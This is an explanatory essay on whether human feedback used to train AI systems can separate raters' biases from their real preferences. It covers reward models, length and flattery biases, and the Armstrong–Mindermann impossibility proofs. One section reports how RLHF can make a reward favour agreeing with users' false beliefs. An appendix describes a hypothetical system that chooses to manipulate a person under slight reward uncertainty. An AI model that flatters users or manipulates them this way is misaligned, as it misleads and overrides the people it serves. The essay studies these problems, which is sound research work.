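# Separating bias from preference in human feedback: the external information required and how far labelled examples of bias can supply it

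## What human feedback records, and what it means to label a bias

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers of chat assistants use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. These judgements are evidence of what people want, but they are also products of haste, habit and suggestion, and a system that learns from them has no obvious way to separate these influences from what people want. Suppose people tend to pick the longer answer. The record of their choices would look the same whether they wanted thoroughness or were merely impressed by length, to a degree that would annoy them if they knew.

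In what follows, a preference is what a person wants, as distinct from what the person picks on one occasion, and a bias is a systematic way in which someone's picks depart from their preferences. (In its other common sense, unfairness between social groups, the word names a different subject.)

### From comparisons to a reward model

A typical rater sees a prompt with two responses side by side and marks which is better, often on a graded scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that has no tie and makes the rater favour one response. With either scale, developers usually reduce the rating to one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the rater judged the response better than the other, and both may be wrong.

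Developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, so that the numbers predict the choices. The standard link between numbers and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and β sets how reliably raters choose the one with the higher score. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) calls β the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring response approaches 1. If r(A) = 2, r(B) = 1 and β = 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 raters in 100 should pick A. With β = 3, about 95 in 100 should.

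Fitting estimates the scores from the recorded choices. The computer starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts them to make those choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the total penalty, where each choice adds −log P and P is the probability the scores give to that choice. With the scores above, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the total and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. If 73 of 100 raters picked A, the total is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's.

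Only the gap between the two scores affects the formula's predictions, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. The formula multiplies β by the gap, so it predicts the same choices for a careful rater with mild tastes (β = 2, gap 0.5) as for a careless one with strong tastes (β = 0.5, gap 2). Developers avoid this ambiguity by fixing β, commonly at 1. Lambert calls the formula a "useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject. Once the reward model exists, developers train the assistant to produce responses that it scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

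### Errors that average out and errors that stay

People do not always answer the same question the same way twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. If every comparison had been equally hard, people who pick their favourite 80% of the time would be expected to repeat their choices at this rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Collecting more labels averages out this noise. With 100 independent labels on such a pair, the share that goes to the favourite will typically be within 4 percentage points of 80%, and with 10,000 it will typically be within 0.4.

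An error can also push all raters the same way. Suppose responses A and B are equally good by the raters' own standards, so the true gap in score is 0, but A contains padding and the raters' bias toward length affects their choices exactly as an extra point of score would. With β at 1, they pick A 73% of the time. The reward model is fitted only to these choices, so it estimates a gap of 1. Ten times as many labels would narrow the estimate around 1 without moving it closer to 0. Checking whether the raters agree with one another, or with themselves three days later, does not help either, because a shared bias produces agreement.

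Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same distinction to the strain that raters may be under while they work, a cause that is so far only a hypothesis. Effects of strain behave like noise if they are independent and centre on a stable preference, but averaging does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, even if every rater works alone.

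Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when a reward learned from raters' choices favours flattery. They remove sampling noise by assuming that the choice probabilities are known exactly, and they let the reward model assign any scores. For prompts in which the user signals a false belief, they pair each response that agrees with the user with each response that corrects the user, and calculate the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response in each pair. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average of those log-odds is positive.

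Average log-odds can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose a correcting response is compared with ten equally likely agreeing ones, losing to nine of them 60% of the time and beating the tenth 99% of the time. Agreement wins more often overall, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. When Shapira and colleagues scored responses with public reward models, they found a tilt towards agreement on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On the rest, the reward favoured the truth.

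The next stage of training then optimises for whatever scores highly. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes the risk that a system will mistake human irrationalities for human values and then optimise for them.

Lowering β does not fix this. As Horter and colleagues point out, a fixed β treats all error as uniform random noise. With a β of 0.5, the reward model's inferred gap in the padded example would be 2 instead of 1, still in the wrong direction.

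Accurate predictions also don't show that a reward model has learned the right reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons. They generated the comparisons from a true reward they had written, so the labels contained no human bias. The reward models correctly predicted between 93% and 98% of fresh comparisons. Yet a robot trained on the learned reward for scratching an itch succeeded in 1.3% of attempts, compared with 97.0% for one trained on the true reward. The reward models had relied on features that happened to accompany success, so an unwanted preference in a reward model does not always come from its raters.

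### The biases that researchers report

Five biases recur in the literature on feedback, with evidence of uneven quality.

- Length: raters favour longer responses, up to the point where repetition sets in according to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew in the data.
- Format: raters favour lists over plain prose; in a sample of 2,500 training examples, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that people chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure.
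- Flattery (or sycophancy): raters favour responses that agree with the user, though *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a modest lean that varied between datasets and was often largest where agreement was appropriate.
- Position: the order of the responses sways the choice; *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses.
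- Anchoring: early information becomes the reference point for later judgements, in the definition of *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026), and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists it among the effects that may falsify labels.

It is unclear whether all of these effects are biases. A numbered list is often easier to read, so some of that 65.5% surely reflects what people want. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, attributes many such effects to tendencies of human judgement rather than annotation errors. Choices also depend on beliefs. In a study reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people's beliefs about what an AI agent could do changed the preferences they stated. The distinction between choice and preference is an old one in economics, and Lambert,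 in *Lecture 8* of his course, traces the objection that they differ to Amartya Sen's work of 1973. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in a 2018 paper that working out how much of an effect is bias requires information from outside the choices.

### What a label can tell a learner

"A labelled example of bias" can mean at least five things, and a learner (the algorithm that tries to work out what people want) can use each differently. The padded response A and the concise response B can illustrate all five.

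A person can label a whole kind of effect as a bias, for example by stating that choosing a response for its length alone is a bias. Armstrong (2020) gives an example of this form about anchoring in *Learning human preferences*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. He calls such inputs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about a person's preferences, beliefs or biases that observing the person cannot fully establish. One such statement classifies every instance of the effect as bias, but the learner must still recognise those instances. A learner that cannot tell when a response was chosen for its length alone will gain little from the statement.

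A mark on a single judgement is narrower and means that this rater's choice of A, in this case, reflects a bias. To produce such marks, Horter and colleagues have a language model read the prompt, the responses and the choice, then estimate the probability that a cognitive bias affected the choice. They attach the estimate to the choice rather than the question because some people may answer the same question without the bias. In their example, the Linda problem devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about a politically committed woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be the more probable. Someone with statistical training picks the first, and a rule that discounted every answer to the question would discount that correct answer too. The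 learner can use such a mark to decide how much weight to give a choice, but not to infer the right answer, since a rater can pick the better response for a bad reason.

A trusted label, by contrast, gives the learner the answer without the reason. Somebody compares A and B again under better conditions, perhaps with more time, and picks B. In narrow domains a program can do the judging, and Lambert describes preference pairs in which one response solves a mathematical problem correctly and the other does not. A trusted label that disagrees with the ordinary one shows that the ordinary one was wrong in this case, and many such labels show the direction of the errors. The learner still has to infer whether length, inattention or ignorance caused them. Trusting these labels is itself an assumption, because slower judgement may only replace one bias with another.

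Counterfactual pairs isolate the effect of a feature by using two responses that differ only in that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues made theirs by having a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate a feature, then rewrite the result to reverse the change, so that both responses in the pair had been through rewriting. Averaged over five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the presence of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices, which suggests that much of the model's preference for these features did not reflect what people preferred. If people prefer the padded version of a response, a learner can estimate how strongly padding sways them, but not whether they want it. That information is added when someone marks the padded version as the worse one, or decides beforehand that length should not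 count.

The remaining kind is the known-goal task, in which the learner knows what the person was trying to achieve. Suppose raters are asked to pick the response with fewer factual errors. If they keep picking A when A has more errors, their mistakes reveal their planner, the rule (errors included) by which they turn preferences into behaviour. Nobody has to label a bias. The Linda problem is also a known-goal task, because "which is more probable?" has a correct answer. The learner can apply its findings to other tasks only if people make the same errors when the learner doesn't know their goal, which is a substantial claim about people.

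### How to count labels

How many labels are needed depends on whether we count judgements marked, kinds of bias covered, or bits of information. The number of judgements marked measures the labelling effort, since each takes somebody's time. The number of kinds of bias covered measures the labels' breadth, since a learner can't learn about anchoring from ten thousand marks on length. Bits measure information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. Lambert describes a thumbs-up-or-down button as a single bit. An eight-point scale can carry up to three bits, but reducing its ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" keeps at most one. A yes-or-no mark that nearly always comes out the same carries less than one bit on average. If 5% of judgements are biased, finding out whether a given one is biased supplies 0.29 bits on average.

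These counts can differ within a single experiment. To calibrate their language-model judge on a dataset with 29 usable kinds of cognitive bias, Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each kind, or 580 marked judgements. The calibration used them only to decide, for each kind, whether the judge's verdicts needed reversing. That is 29 yes-or-no decisions, or at most 29 bits. None of these figures includes what the judge had already learned in training about what psychologists call a bias, and that may well be most of the information involved.

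So the first question about any method is what outside information it used, including information from a pretrained model or from a researcher's choice of which features to test. The second is whether labels and behaviour can replace one another. No number of extra comparisons from the same raters would have changed the gap of 1 in the padded example, but a large amount of behavioural data might let a learner apply one label to many cases, and enough trusted labels might make ordinary feedback unnecessary. The third is how much labelling is enough, how to count it, and whether the goal is a reward model that drops one known bias or one that recovers what people want.

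## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate bias from preference

In the padded example, more comparisons from the same raters did not reduce the learner's error. The learner could instead use broader data on people's behaviour, including what they buy, say and regret as well as what they click. In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the extreme case, which he called the easy goal inference problem. A learner with unlimited computing power has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thought that even this version was far from solved.

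The table already predicts the person perfectly, so pursuing better prediction, the usual aim of machine learning, gives no further guidance. A system that copies the table also copies the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, it needs a model of which behaviour is mistaken, and Christiano doubted that such a model would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

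Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this difficulty as theorems in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which they presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2018.

### Any reward can explain the behaviour

They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants and gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p represents how the person acts on those wants, including any errors. It takes a reward function and returns a policy π, a complete rule for what the person does in each situation. A pair is compatible with the observed policy if p(R) = π. If a rater always picks the padded response, one compatible pair has a reward function that favours length and a planner that makes no mistakes. Another has a reward function that favours brevity and a planner that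 is misled by length.

The learner knows the policy π exactly, so there is no sampling noise and nothing left to observe. Theorem 1 states that for any π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function. The theorem also states that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward function, which is true by definition. So complete knowledge of behaviour rules out no reward function, and rules out only the planners that cannot produce that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

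How much could a wrong guess cost? If V is the total reward that a policy can expect to earn, the regret of a policy is the V of the best policy minus its own V. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 for systems whose reward signal is corrupted. For any policy π that an AI system follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

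In words, under some reward function, the system's policy has at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose that under some R the best policy earns 10, the worst earns 0, and the system's policy earns 7, for a regret of 3. If the person's true reward is −R, the best policy earns 0 and the system's policy earns −7, for a regret of 7. The two regrets always add up to 10, the full distance from best to worst, so at least one of them must be 5 or more. The person's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, so the system can't tell from that behaviour which regret it faces. This is a worst-case result and doesn't imply that systems trained on human feedback usually do this badly.

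A learner that knows the planner still faces a milder ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour then determines the reward only up to "shaping", meaning added amounts that depend on the situation and cancel out over time, like a deposit that is later returned. Economists who estimate preferences from choices have the same problem and solve it only by adding restrictions, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. For example, they may treat the reward as known (a player who serves gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise) to estimate the player's beliefs. Some ambiguities also disappear when the learner observes a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Theorem 1 still holds despite this, because π already covers every situation and a suitable planner can account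 for all of them.

Developers rarely have anything like a complete policy, but pairwise comparisons leave the same gap. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds that a rater picks the first response as

η + βΔ

where Δ is how much better the first response is on full reflection, β is how much of that difference the rater notices, and η is a pull from something else, such as order or format. In the padded example the log-odds were 1. That fits Δ = 0 with a pull of 1, which is how the example was built. It also fits Δ = 1 with no pull, and with β at 1 it fits Δ = −2 with a pull of 3, which would mean that the padded response is much the worse one. Xing proves that reward, attention and pull are not separately identifiable from comparisons alone, and that a richer model or a prior does not repair this.

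Some distortions can be detected from choices alone. If the choices depend on one score per response, the log-odds must add up, so if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A must beat C by 2. Uneven attention generally breaks this rule, and Xing found violations larger than sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A consistent bias towards familiar formats, like most of the biases that developers worry about, doesn't break the rule, because the reward model can absorb it into each response's score.

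*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that covers all such cases. Suppose two worlds would produce the same records of a person, but the person's preferred action differs between them. A procedure that uses only the records must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its chances of naming the right action in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong half the time or more. Adding records of the same kind does not change this. The proof applies only where two such worlds exist, so preferences may still be learnable when an assumption rules one of them out.

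### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that Theorem 1 remains a problem even when the learner prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. Such a preference usually weakens results of this type, known as No Free Lunch theorems. It might be expected to weaken Theorem 1 too, because the planner in the proof ignores what the person wants, and nobody would accept that as an account of a human being. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a given computer language that outputs a description of the object.

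They then build three absurd ("degenerate") explanations out of the policy itself:

- (p_π, 0): the person wants nothing, and the planner p_π produces π regardless.
- (p_g, R_π): the reward R_π is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the greedy planner p_g always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- (−p_g, −R_π): whatever the person does scores −1, anything else scores 0, and the planner always takes the lowest-scoring action.

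Lemma 6 shows that all three degenerate pairs are compatible with π. They are also simple. The shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R), including the true one, can be turned into a program for a degenerate pair by adding an instruction that applies p to R, which gives π, and a few more that put π into one of the three forms above. The new program is longer only by these few instructions, so no degenerate pair can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7).

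For the argument about opposites, define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p does with the negative of that reward. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. Turning one pair into the other takes two minus signs in either direction, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) have almost the same complexity (Proposition 8). A learner that relies on simplicity therefore has almost no basis for distinguishing what a person wants from its exact opposite.

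These propositions put the absurd explanations close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with supporting arguments but no proof, that the true explanation lies well above it. A reasonable pair has to state how large a person's errors are in every situation. For anchoring, where a number people have just heard sways what they will pay, the pair must include how far it sways each person and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain none of this information, since the person's error is zero everywhere in the first two and constant in the third.

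They also point out that people disagree about what counts as an error. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people break a standard axiom of rational choice, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The decomposition a person finds reasonable therefore depends on their culture and history as well as on the behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one. This last argument seems to me the weakest of the three, because a short program can be hard to find.

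The paper prominently notes that its result is limited because program length depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 encodes the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the right answer. Propositions 7 and 8 hold only for languages in which the wrapping and the minus signs add little to program length. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and two languages' measures of complexity can differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

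An appendix covers other measures of complexity. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the first degenerate pair, because its planner ignores the reward and runs as fast as the policy. It also does not rule out the other two if planners can read a reward function's source code. Restricting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another elsewhere could still meet that requirement. In a note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, the researcher Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He takes the result as suggestive about the other complexity penalties that machine-learning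 systems use.

### Objections and replies

The force of "almost the same complexity" depends on the size of the gap. Under the usual weighting, each additional bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, so a gap of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. In the conference's published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer complained that the draft set no upper limit on this gap, and that the result meant little without one. The reviewer also noted that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound, and still thought so after reading the authors' reply. Another reviewer objected that a paper with strong claims about human behaviour involved no humans. That objection matters for the conjecture, which depends on what human biases are like, but not for Theorem 1, which no experiment could overturn.

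A deeper objection is that the true pair may be the simplest after all. Every degenerate pair contains π. If the shortest way to compute π is to apply the person's real planner to the person's real wants, then every degenerate pair contains the true pair plus some extra code, and a learner that tries programs in order of length will reach the true pair first. Propositions 7 and 8 are consistent with this. Pointing out that human irrationality is complicated does not answer the objection, because human behaviour is complicated too, and only the difference in their complexity matters.

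The answer to this objection is that a reasonable pair can be used to compute both the behaviour and how mistaken it is in each situation. If no short program can compute those mistakes from the behaviour alone, the pair must be more complex than the behaviour. The draft sent to the reviewers explicitly assumed that no such program exists. The reviewer who had worried about the constant at first called the assumption strong and unjustified, then found the explanation for it convincing. I think the assumption is probably right, but the main evidence for it is that nobody has found such a program. Even if it is wrong, simplicity would favour the true reward over its opposite only by the length of two minus signs.

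The argument also seems to apply to physics, where simplicity works well. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers a version of this problem, using a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can distinguish this theory from general relativity, but this is harmless because both give the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make the same predictions, but an AI system will act very differently depending on which one it uses. In an example from a commenter on the essay, one system might decide that people drink coffee by mistake, since they would rather not need it, and another might decide that people avoid heroin by mistake, since those who try it act as if they want it.

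This reply is incomplete, because physicists also ask what would have happened if things had started differently. To answer that, they need to separate the laws from the starting conditions, much as the learner needs to separate the planner from the reward. If simplicity can find the right split in physics, it might also find it in people, depending on whether people contain anything that corresponds to R. A simple description might separate wants from errors if behaviour really does come from a fallible planner acting on a stable set of wants. But if "wants plus errors" is only a convenient way to describe a tangle of processes, there may be no right split to find.

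Other critics accept that the learner needs assumptions but think that obvious ones will do. One commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* points out that a man who picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich evidently did not want to stab himself, and that this single observation is enough to rule out several of the absurd rewards. Armstrong agrees that excluding any particular reward is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but he worries that too many wrong rewards are simpler than the right one. He argues that excluding them all with examples amounts to writing out the right reward by hand. That would not be so if each example excluded a large class of rewards at once, but whether labels generalise in this way is a separate dispute.

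A comment on *reward learning summary*, Armstrong's post condensing the argument, suggests a more systematic assumption. It would treat planners as more probable the more reward they earn on average when given a randomly chosen reward function, because evolution favours minds that get what they want. This counts against the planner that ignores its reward and the one that seeks the lowest reward. But the perfectly rational planner scores highest, and it reproduces everything the person does when paired with R_π. Used alone, the assumption would therefore push a learner towards treating every bias as a preference.

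### What has to come from outside

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Theorem 1 applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, which are the normative assumptions of the previous section. Armstrong's favourite example is anchoring. In the experiment he describes in *Three anchorings*, people consider the last two digits of their social security number as a price for some chocolates before they name the price they would pay, and the digits affect their answer. Nearly everybody calls this a bias rather than a preference for naming prices close to numbers they have heard.

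Asking the person does not by itself supply such information, because saying "that was a mistake", or ticking a box marked "bias", is one more action, and π already includes it. A planner that accounts for all of someone's choices can also account for all of their labels. A label adds outside information only if the learner assumes that it is at least usually true. Armstrong and Mindermann would not accept people's self-assessments without question, since trivial things such as the order of questions can change them.

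It would sometimes help a learner to see how a person reaches a decision, as well as the decision itself. In the paper's final appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. Only one pair of cards would let him beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call. If we could read her algorithm, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, which would suggest that she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, that would suggest that she wants to lose to him. Either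 inference requires knowing that some quantity in her brain represents her chance of winning, and quantities in a brain are not labelled.

Even when we know an agent's whole algorithm, we may not be able to tell its biases from its preferences. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one of two buttons and changes to the other each time an observer flips a switch. The agent might prefer the first button and be coerced by the switch into pressing the second, it might prefer the second and be freed by the switch to press it, or the switch might change which button it enjoys pressing. In *Anchoring vs Taste* he proposes that an influence is a preference if it passes through the same internal component that carries taste, and a bias if it bypasses that component. He then describes two agents that behave identically but are wired differently. Under this rule, anchoring is a bias and the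 effect of nuts in the chocolate is a preference in the first agent, and the reverse holds in the second. The rule gives answers, but it is itself a normative assumption about wiring.

A nearly correct estimate of a person's reward may not be enough, either. In another appendix, a system can leave a person alone or manipulate them into pursuing some easy goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system assigns 99% probability to the person's real reward and 1% to a strange one under which people want whatever they have been manipulated into wanting. Leaving the person alone earns 10 under either reward. Manipulating them earns 100 under the strange reward and 9.5 under the real one, so its expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, and the system chooses to manipulate.

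### The chocolate auction

Armstrong made the case more briefly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021). He argued that human biases and preferences together contain more information than human behaviour, so behaviour alone does not give a learner enough information to identify them. A commenter doubted the premise because behaviour contains a great deal of information, much of it irrelevant to what anyone wants. Armstrong replied that the hypothesis "humans are always fully rational" explains all the behaviour and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

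That reply relies on the simplicity argument again, and its premise needs some care. A pair (p, R) determines the behaviour, but the behaviour does not determine the pair, so every explanation, even an absurd one, contains more information than the behaviour. The extra information may be anything from a few symbols to an encyclopaedia. The information argument therefore shows that some information is missing, but not how much.

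*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) works through a small example. A person bids for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to you. The auctioneer mentions a number, either 60 or 0, and then describes the chocolate as "sweet" if it is milk or "sour" if it is dark. The person values their favourite kind at €40 and the other at €30. Hearing 60 raises a bid by €10, and hearing 0 lowers it by €10. The person bids €50 for milk after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark, the bids are €40 and €20.

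It seems that this person prefers milk chocolate and suffers from anchoring. But the person might instead get €10 worth of satisfaction from naming prices near a number they have just heard, and then the same bids are perfectly rational. The words offer a further possibility. Suppose the person really prefers dark, but "sweet" adds €10 to any bid and "sour" takes €10 off. Milk is then worth €30 and gets a bid of €40 before the number has its effect, while dark is worth €40 and gets €30. These are the bids of someone who prefers milk. And the effect of the words could be a bias, or the description could truly change how much the person enjoys the chocolate. That gives six explanations for one set of bids:

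| | The number's effect | The word's effect | Favourite chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | preference | none | milk |
| 2 | bias | none | milk |
| 3 | preference | bias | dark |
| 4 | bias | bias | dark |
| 5 | preference | preference | dark |
| 6 | bias | preference | dark |

If all six are equally likely beforehand, choosing among them takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. The choice matters because a system giving this person an unlabelled bar of chocolate should pick milk in the first two cases and dark in the rest.

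Two labels can be enough to identify one row. The label "the number's effect is a bias" leaves rows 2, 4 and 6, and supplies one bit. The label "the word changes this person's bids, and that is a bias" then leaves only row 4, and supplies the other 1.6 bits. If the second label stated only that any effect of the word would be a bias, row 2 would also remain, because the word has no effect there, and the learner still couldn't tell whether the person prefers milk or dark. The count also depends on the list, and these six rows are a tiny sample of all the possible planners and rewards that Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers.

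Letting the person choose the number that the auctioneer mentions, without adding labels, would still not rule out the explanations in which the number's effect is a preference. Someone who enjoys naming prices close to that number should choose 0, so that they can bid low and still get the satisfaction. Someone who knows about their anchoring bias should choose their own valuation, to cancel it, and someone who is unaware of it might choose at random. If the person chooses their own valuation, this seems to refute the preference explanations, but Armstrong points out that those explanations still fit if we add another desire, which is that the person, when asked to choose a number, likes to name one close to what the chocolate is worth to them.

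That sounds absurdly contrived, and Armstrong agrees that it is false of people. He argues that it sounds contrived because we already assume a lot about people, including that they want more money and that they either know about anchoring or consider the number irrelevant. An experiment that replaced "sour" with "savoury" would likewise rely on knowing that only "sour" has unpleasant associations. A learner without these assumptions would have no reason to prefer our explanation to the contrived one. In any case, the theorem assumes that the learner already knows the result of every such experiment, since π includes what the person would do in all of them.

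Still, the assumptions that make an experiment informative can be modest. If the auctioneer sold the chocolate without describing it, a person in row 1 or 2 would value milk at €40, and a person in any other row would value dark at €40. Only an invented desire that applies to undescribed chocolate could make this result ambiguous, and most people would rule such desires out. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that interventions can make preferences identifiable if the learner assumes that the person's bias belongs to one particular family.

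## Arguments over whether a few labels would be enough

Nobody could write a separate label to rule out every wrong account of what a person wants, so a small set of labels is useful only if each one also settles many unlabelled cases. In his August 2020 essay *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong describes one scenario in which labels generalise this way and another in which they don't. He leaves open which one applies to people.

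### Two scenarios

Both scenarios start from a consequence of the impossibility proof. Any quantity that a learner can easily extract from behaviour will typically mix preferences, beliefs and biases. For example, a rater's tendency to favour long answers would reflect both a wish for thoroughness and a bias towards padding.

In the optimistic scenario, people supply a small set of labels, which Armstrong calls D. His examples are an illustration of anchoring labelled as a bias, and statements that people are at least weakly rational and that they often fail to think of actions they have never seen. Programmers may also add to D without noticing whenever they correct an "obvious" mistake. The learner uses D to form rough categories of preference, belief and bias, which help it make sense of D′, the huge body of relevant human writing, such as psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels. D′ contains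 far more information than D, so the labels only have to teach the learner how to interpret D′. The learner can then combine D and D′ with π, the person's behaviour, to work out what the person wants.

D′ could not do this by itself, because the proof applies to writing as it does to any other behaviour. A learner can hold that everyone always acts rationally and that their writings are "speech acts", said for their effect, like a dishonest politician's speech. Adding the behaviour of every human who has ever lived would not refute this. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong imagines a superintelligent system that has all of Wikipedia and social science and can predict and manipulate people perfectly. It could still conclude that humans are fully rational and, he says, would not be wrong.

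In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases share so many mechanisms that a few examples cannot separate them. Anchoring works very much like a taste. Racial bias, hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were) and the illusion of control don't resemble anchoring, or one another. If some biases are closer to preferences than to other biases, then biases don't form a natural group, and a learner couldn't identify the rest from a few examples. Armstrong finds this plausible because the brain reuses its parts. Moral feelings about purity, for example, reuse some of the emotion of disgust.

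A learner in this position does well on cases similar to its labelled examples and badly on others. Suppose D covers anchoring and length. The learner sorts new cases of both correctly but classes flattery as a preference, because flattery acts through the same feelings as friendship. If somebody corrects that mistake, the learner makes a similar one with the next kind of effect that D doesn't cover. The number of labels needed therefore grows with the number of kinds of bias, and nobody has a complete list of those.

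### Why a cleverer learner might not help

Armstrong argues that intelligence alone would not enable a system to separate bias from preference using the written record. His example is a remark that a website attributes to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Taken literally, the remark ranks three outcomes by how much people want them. A sensible reader would instead ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through, and how wars and people have changed since. Answering those questions requires knowledge of preferences, beliefs and typical human errors, which the system was supposed to get from reading.

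So the learner needs the categories to interpret the text it would learn them from. Psychologists also write for other people, and may leave out assumptions that every human reader shares. A learner without those assumptions would treat a psychology paper as one more piece of behaviour that it could have predicted. Armstrong thinks more intelligence doesn't solve this problem, because the learner lacks a definition of the task. He compares the learner to AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Even AIXI would misclassify images if its labels were wrong or if it had too few examples of the ambiguous cases.

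Yet people distinguish each other's biases from their preferences every day, which suggests that a machine could copy their method. Armstrong supposes that the brain contains a "Human Agency Interpreter", a component that infers other people's wants and mistakes, largely by projecting our own onto them. If a few examples and a Wikipedia page on theory of mind are enough for a learner to find this component, it can use the component's judgements. If the component can't be cleanly separated from the rest of the brain, the learner faces the same problem again in trying to identify it.

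In the exchange around *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a commenter called Veedrac objects that preferences are real features of the world, and compares them to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and neither scale is simpler, but some things are still hotter than others. Likewise, having many mathematical models of someone's preferences wouldn't show that the preferences are a matter of interpretation. Armstrong replies that an outside observer with no human empathy would not attribute any particular set of preferences to us. Even an AI system that already predicted us perfectly would need something like our empathy to separate wants from errors as we do.

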